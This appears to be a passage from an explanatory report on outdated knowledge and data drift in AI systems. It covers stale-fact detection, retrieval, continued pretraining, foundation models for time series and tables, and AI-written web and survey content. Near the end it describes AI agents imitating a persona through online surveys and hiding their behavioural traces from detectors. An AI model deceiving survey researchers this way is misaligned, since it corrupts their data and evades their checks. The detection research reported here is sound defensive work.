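A model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found that methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.56. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using facts known to have changed or stayed the same after the cut-off. It reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.93. The model has no record of the later changes, so the classifier has probably learned which facts are likely to change. If only 20% of answers could be checked, using the classifier to choose them would find 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% using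 the model's uncertainty.

### Web search and supplied documents

A system that searches the web can find facts from after its training cut-off without retraining. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this on 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly. With its own web search, its accuracy was 93.5%, not counting questions it declined to answer. In a controlled version with seven model configurations, search raised accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

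Most of the remaining errors came when a model relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. In one case, Luna searched once and confirmed someone as PayPal's chief executive who had been replaced five months earlier. In the controlled tests, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Harder questions might make a model more likely both to rely on extracts and to give an outdated answer, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt for 50 sports claims.

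| Model | Outdated claims accepted, model had to find the page | Outdated claims accepted, page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page nearly eliminated the errors of the two larger models but only halved those of the smallest.

A search can also return old pages alongside new ones. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after it. Seven small models that had no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, and labelling each passage with its date reduced that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. These models were also larger or came from other developers, so knowledge of the reform may not fully explain the difference.

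In ordinary use, search now works well for most news questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on questions about the day's news over 14 days. They answered 88.1% correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%. On a similar test in 2022, the best retrieval systems answered roughly 60% correctly.

A problem similar to the one in the invented school database has been measured in programming. Software libraries replace old functions with new ones, but code that uses the old ones often keeps working for a while. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested a baseline model on tasks chosen for this problem. The model solved 30.5% of them if old functions counted as correct and 22.0% if they did not, so more than a quarter of its working solutions used outdated functions. Supplying documentation for the right version narrowed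 the gap from 8.5 percentage points to 3.7.

### Continued training on newer text

Developers can also train an existing model further on recent text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using educational web pages collected after each model's cut-off. They then asked the models about news from before and after the cut-off.

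Five of the six models improved on the later news, but the average gain was only 0.043 on the F1 scale of 0 to 1. The researchers reported the best of several training settings for each model, which may slightly overstate the gain. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most overall on the later news, changed 11.8% of its answers to multiple-choice questions about that news from wrong to right and 6.0% from right to wrong.

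Some of the gain probably came from general background rather than specific facts, because five of the six models also improved on news published after the newest training pages, which could not have contained the events. The average improvement across all six was 0.028.

The models showed little sign of catastrophic forgetting. Five became better at questions about older news too, and average scores on 13 general tasks changed by no more than 0.01. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the web data, in which only 30% to 40% of the page addresses were new, so the models were trained on much of the old material again.

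Continued training doesn't remove the old facts. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), models trained on updated facts still accepted the old versions as true more than 97% of the time when the prompt set the date to December 2023. Keeping both versions is useful for questions about the past, but the model can still give the old one when a question has no date.

### Does broad training make change less of a problem?

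A large pretrained model might cope with change without retraining, because its training data covers many kinds of change and it takes in current data each time someone uses it. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they gave the models in the earnings test each company's latest published accounts and guidance and asked for a forecast of the next quarter. Errors were about twice as large in the later period, but they also doubled for the older comparison model, and no model's error rose significantly more than that. Sol had lost much of its ability to recall results, with no measurable loss in its ability to forecast them.

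Another of their tests suggests the opposite. When the models ranked 30 American stocks and funds by expected return, their rank correlation with the actual returns fell by 0.33 relative to the older model. The fall in China was small and not significant. Some of the models' earlier success in the United States may have come from memorized market outcomes.

Pretrained time series models, such as Chronos and TimesFM, forecast a series from its recent history without fitting any parameters to that series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports benchmark results in which three such models had lower error than every statistical and neural baseline. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared pretrained models with classical methods on 30 datasets. On seasonal series with fewer than 700 training points, pretrained models were the only good choice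 when less than a fifth of the history was available, but classical methods overtook them on half of those datasets as the history grew. A structural break also reduces the useful history, because it makes much of the older data misleading, so pretrained models could be most useful soon after one.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, 2025) tested three pretrained forecasters on economic data that contained breaks. The forecasters lost accuracy during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models. This evidence is limited because the study covered only one economic series.

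*TS-Fault* (2026) reports a much worse result. It corrupted the structure of test series, for example by disrupting their usual cycles or the way several series move together. Its three pretrained models were among the most accurate of the 21 tested on clean data, but had the three largest errors on corrupted data. The paper suggests that they relied too heavily on patterns learned in pretraining. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) also found that accuracy depended strongly on how closely the pretraining data resembled the new series. A lasting economic change differs from corrupted data because a model can adjust to it as new values replace the old ones in its input, so these results and the better ones can both be right.

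A pretrained model for tables, such as TabPFN, takes a set of old rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new rows. If the lender in the invented credit example gave it only the old applications, its predictions would still be based on the 30% default rate among applicants without a landline. Its broad training would contain no information about how that group had since changed. *TabDivER* (2026) found this problem in industrial data split by date, where old rows that closely resembled a new one could carry outdated outcomes. Using a more varied set of old rows helped one model with little room for input, but could harm models that already had a good method for selecting rows. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the effect of distribution shift on such models as underexplored, so there is little reason yet to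 prefer them to ordinary models when the data are drifting.

### AI-written text on the web

Developers who update a model with recent web pages also train it on text that other models wrote. Web pages have the same format whether a person or a model wrote them, just as phone numbers kept their ten digits when they came to identify a person instead of a household. Researchers therefore have to infer the shift to model-written text from the wording.

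A detector misses some AI-written pages and flags some human ones, so the share it flags needs the same correction as the share flagged by the nuisance-call filter under label shift. False alarms matter most when AI-written text is rare. For example, if a hypothetical detector flags 90% of AI-written pages and 3% of human ones, the true share is 2.3% when it flags 5% of all pages and 25.3% when it flags 25%.

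In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms, and let the error rates vary with features such as language and page length. The share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Growth increased from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025.

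| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore probably collect less AI-written text, but could not avoid it.

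Estimates for narrower collections depend heavily on the method. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examined computer science review papers from 2025. One method estimated that 28.2% of their content was AI-generated, while a commercial-style detector flagged 43.3% of the papers. These are different quantities, but both had risen steeply since 2023. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) found that the share of websites dominated by machine-written text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025.

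The effect of model-written text on later models is less certain than its spread. Visokay and colleagues expect future models to write more like earlier ones, but they measured web pages and did not test models trained on them. Outdated facts might also reappear in newly dated text. If a model trained on old data wrote advice in 2026 that assumed every family had a landline, a later model could learn it as current advice. Including a date in the question would then help less.

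### AI-written survey answers

Many researchers now collect answers online, where a respondent can paste questions into a chatbot or let an AI agent complete the whole survey. As with coverage bias, the error depends on the share of AI answers and how far they differ from the rest. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers come from AI, and 70% of those support a proposal compared with 50% of the human answers, measured support is 52%.

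Suppose a detector flags 80% of the AI answers and 5% of the human ones. Removing everything it flags leaves 875 answers, 20 of them from AI, and lowers the estimate to about 50.5%. It also removes 45 real people. If they differ from the other respondents, perhaps because they write unusually formal English, the survey has a new coverage problem.

Researchers rely mostly on their own judgement to spot AI-generated answers in crowdsourced data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid people online to write text. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated answers, usually from the writing style, and only five of these 44 researchers used automated detectors. Just over half of the 44 excluded such answers, while 13.6% included some without special treatment. The other 56 researchers may have received AI-generated answers without noticing.

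*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared AI-generated answers to three real surveys with human ones. Existing detectors easily caught simple AI use, but did little better than guessing when an agent imitated a particular kind of person throughout the survey. Such agents still left traces in how they behaved as respondents. Combining these traces gave an AUC that was on average 0.14 higher than the best existing detector's, although targeted instructions to the agent could hide individual traces.

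*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested 250 people on two paid survey platforms and recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and switches between browser tabs. It recommends tracking keystrokes, asking directly about AI use and including open-ended attention checks. AI agents often identified themselves and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but researchers cannot rely on every agent doing so. Researchers have to record keystrokes during the survey because they cannot recover them from the finished text.
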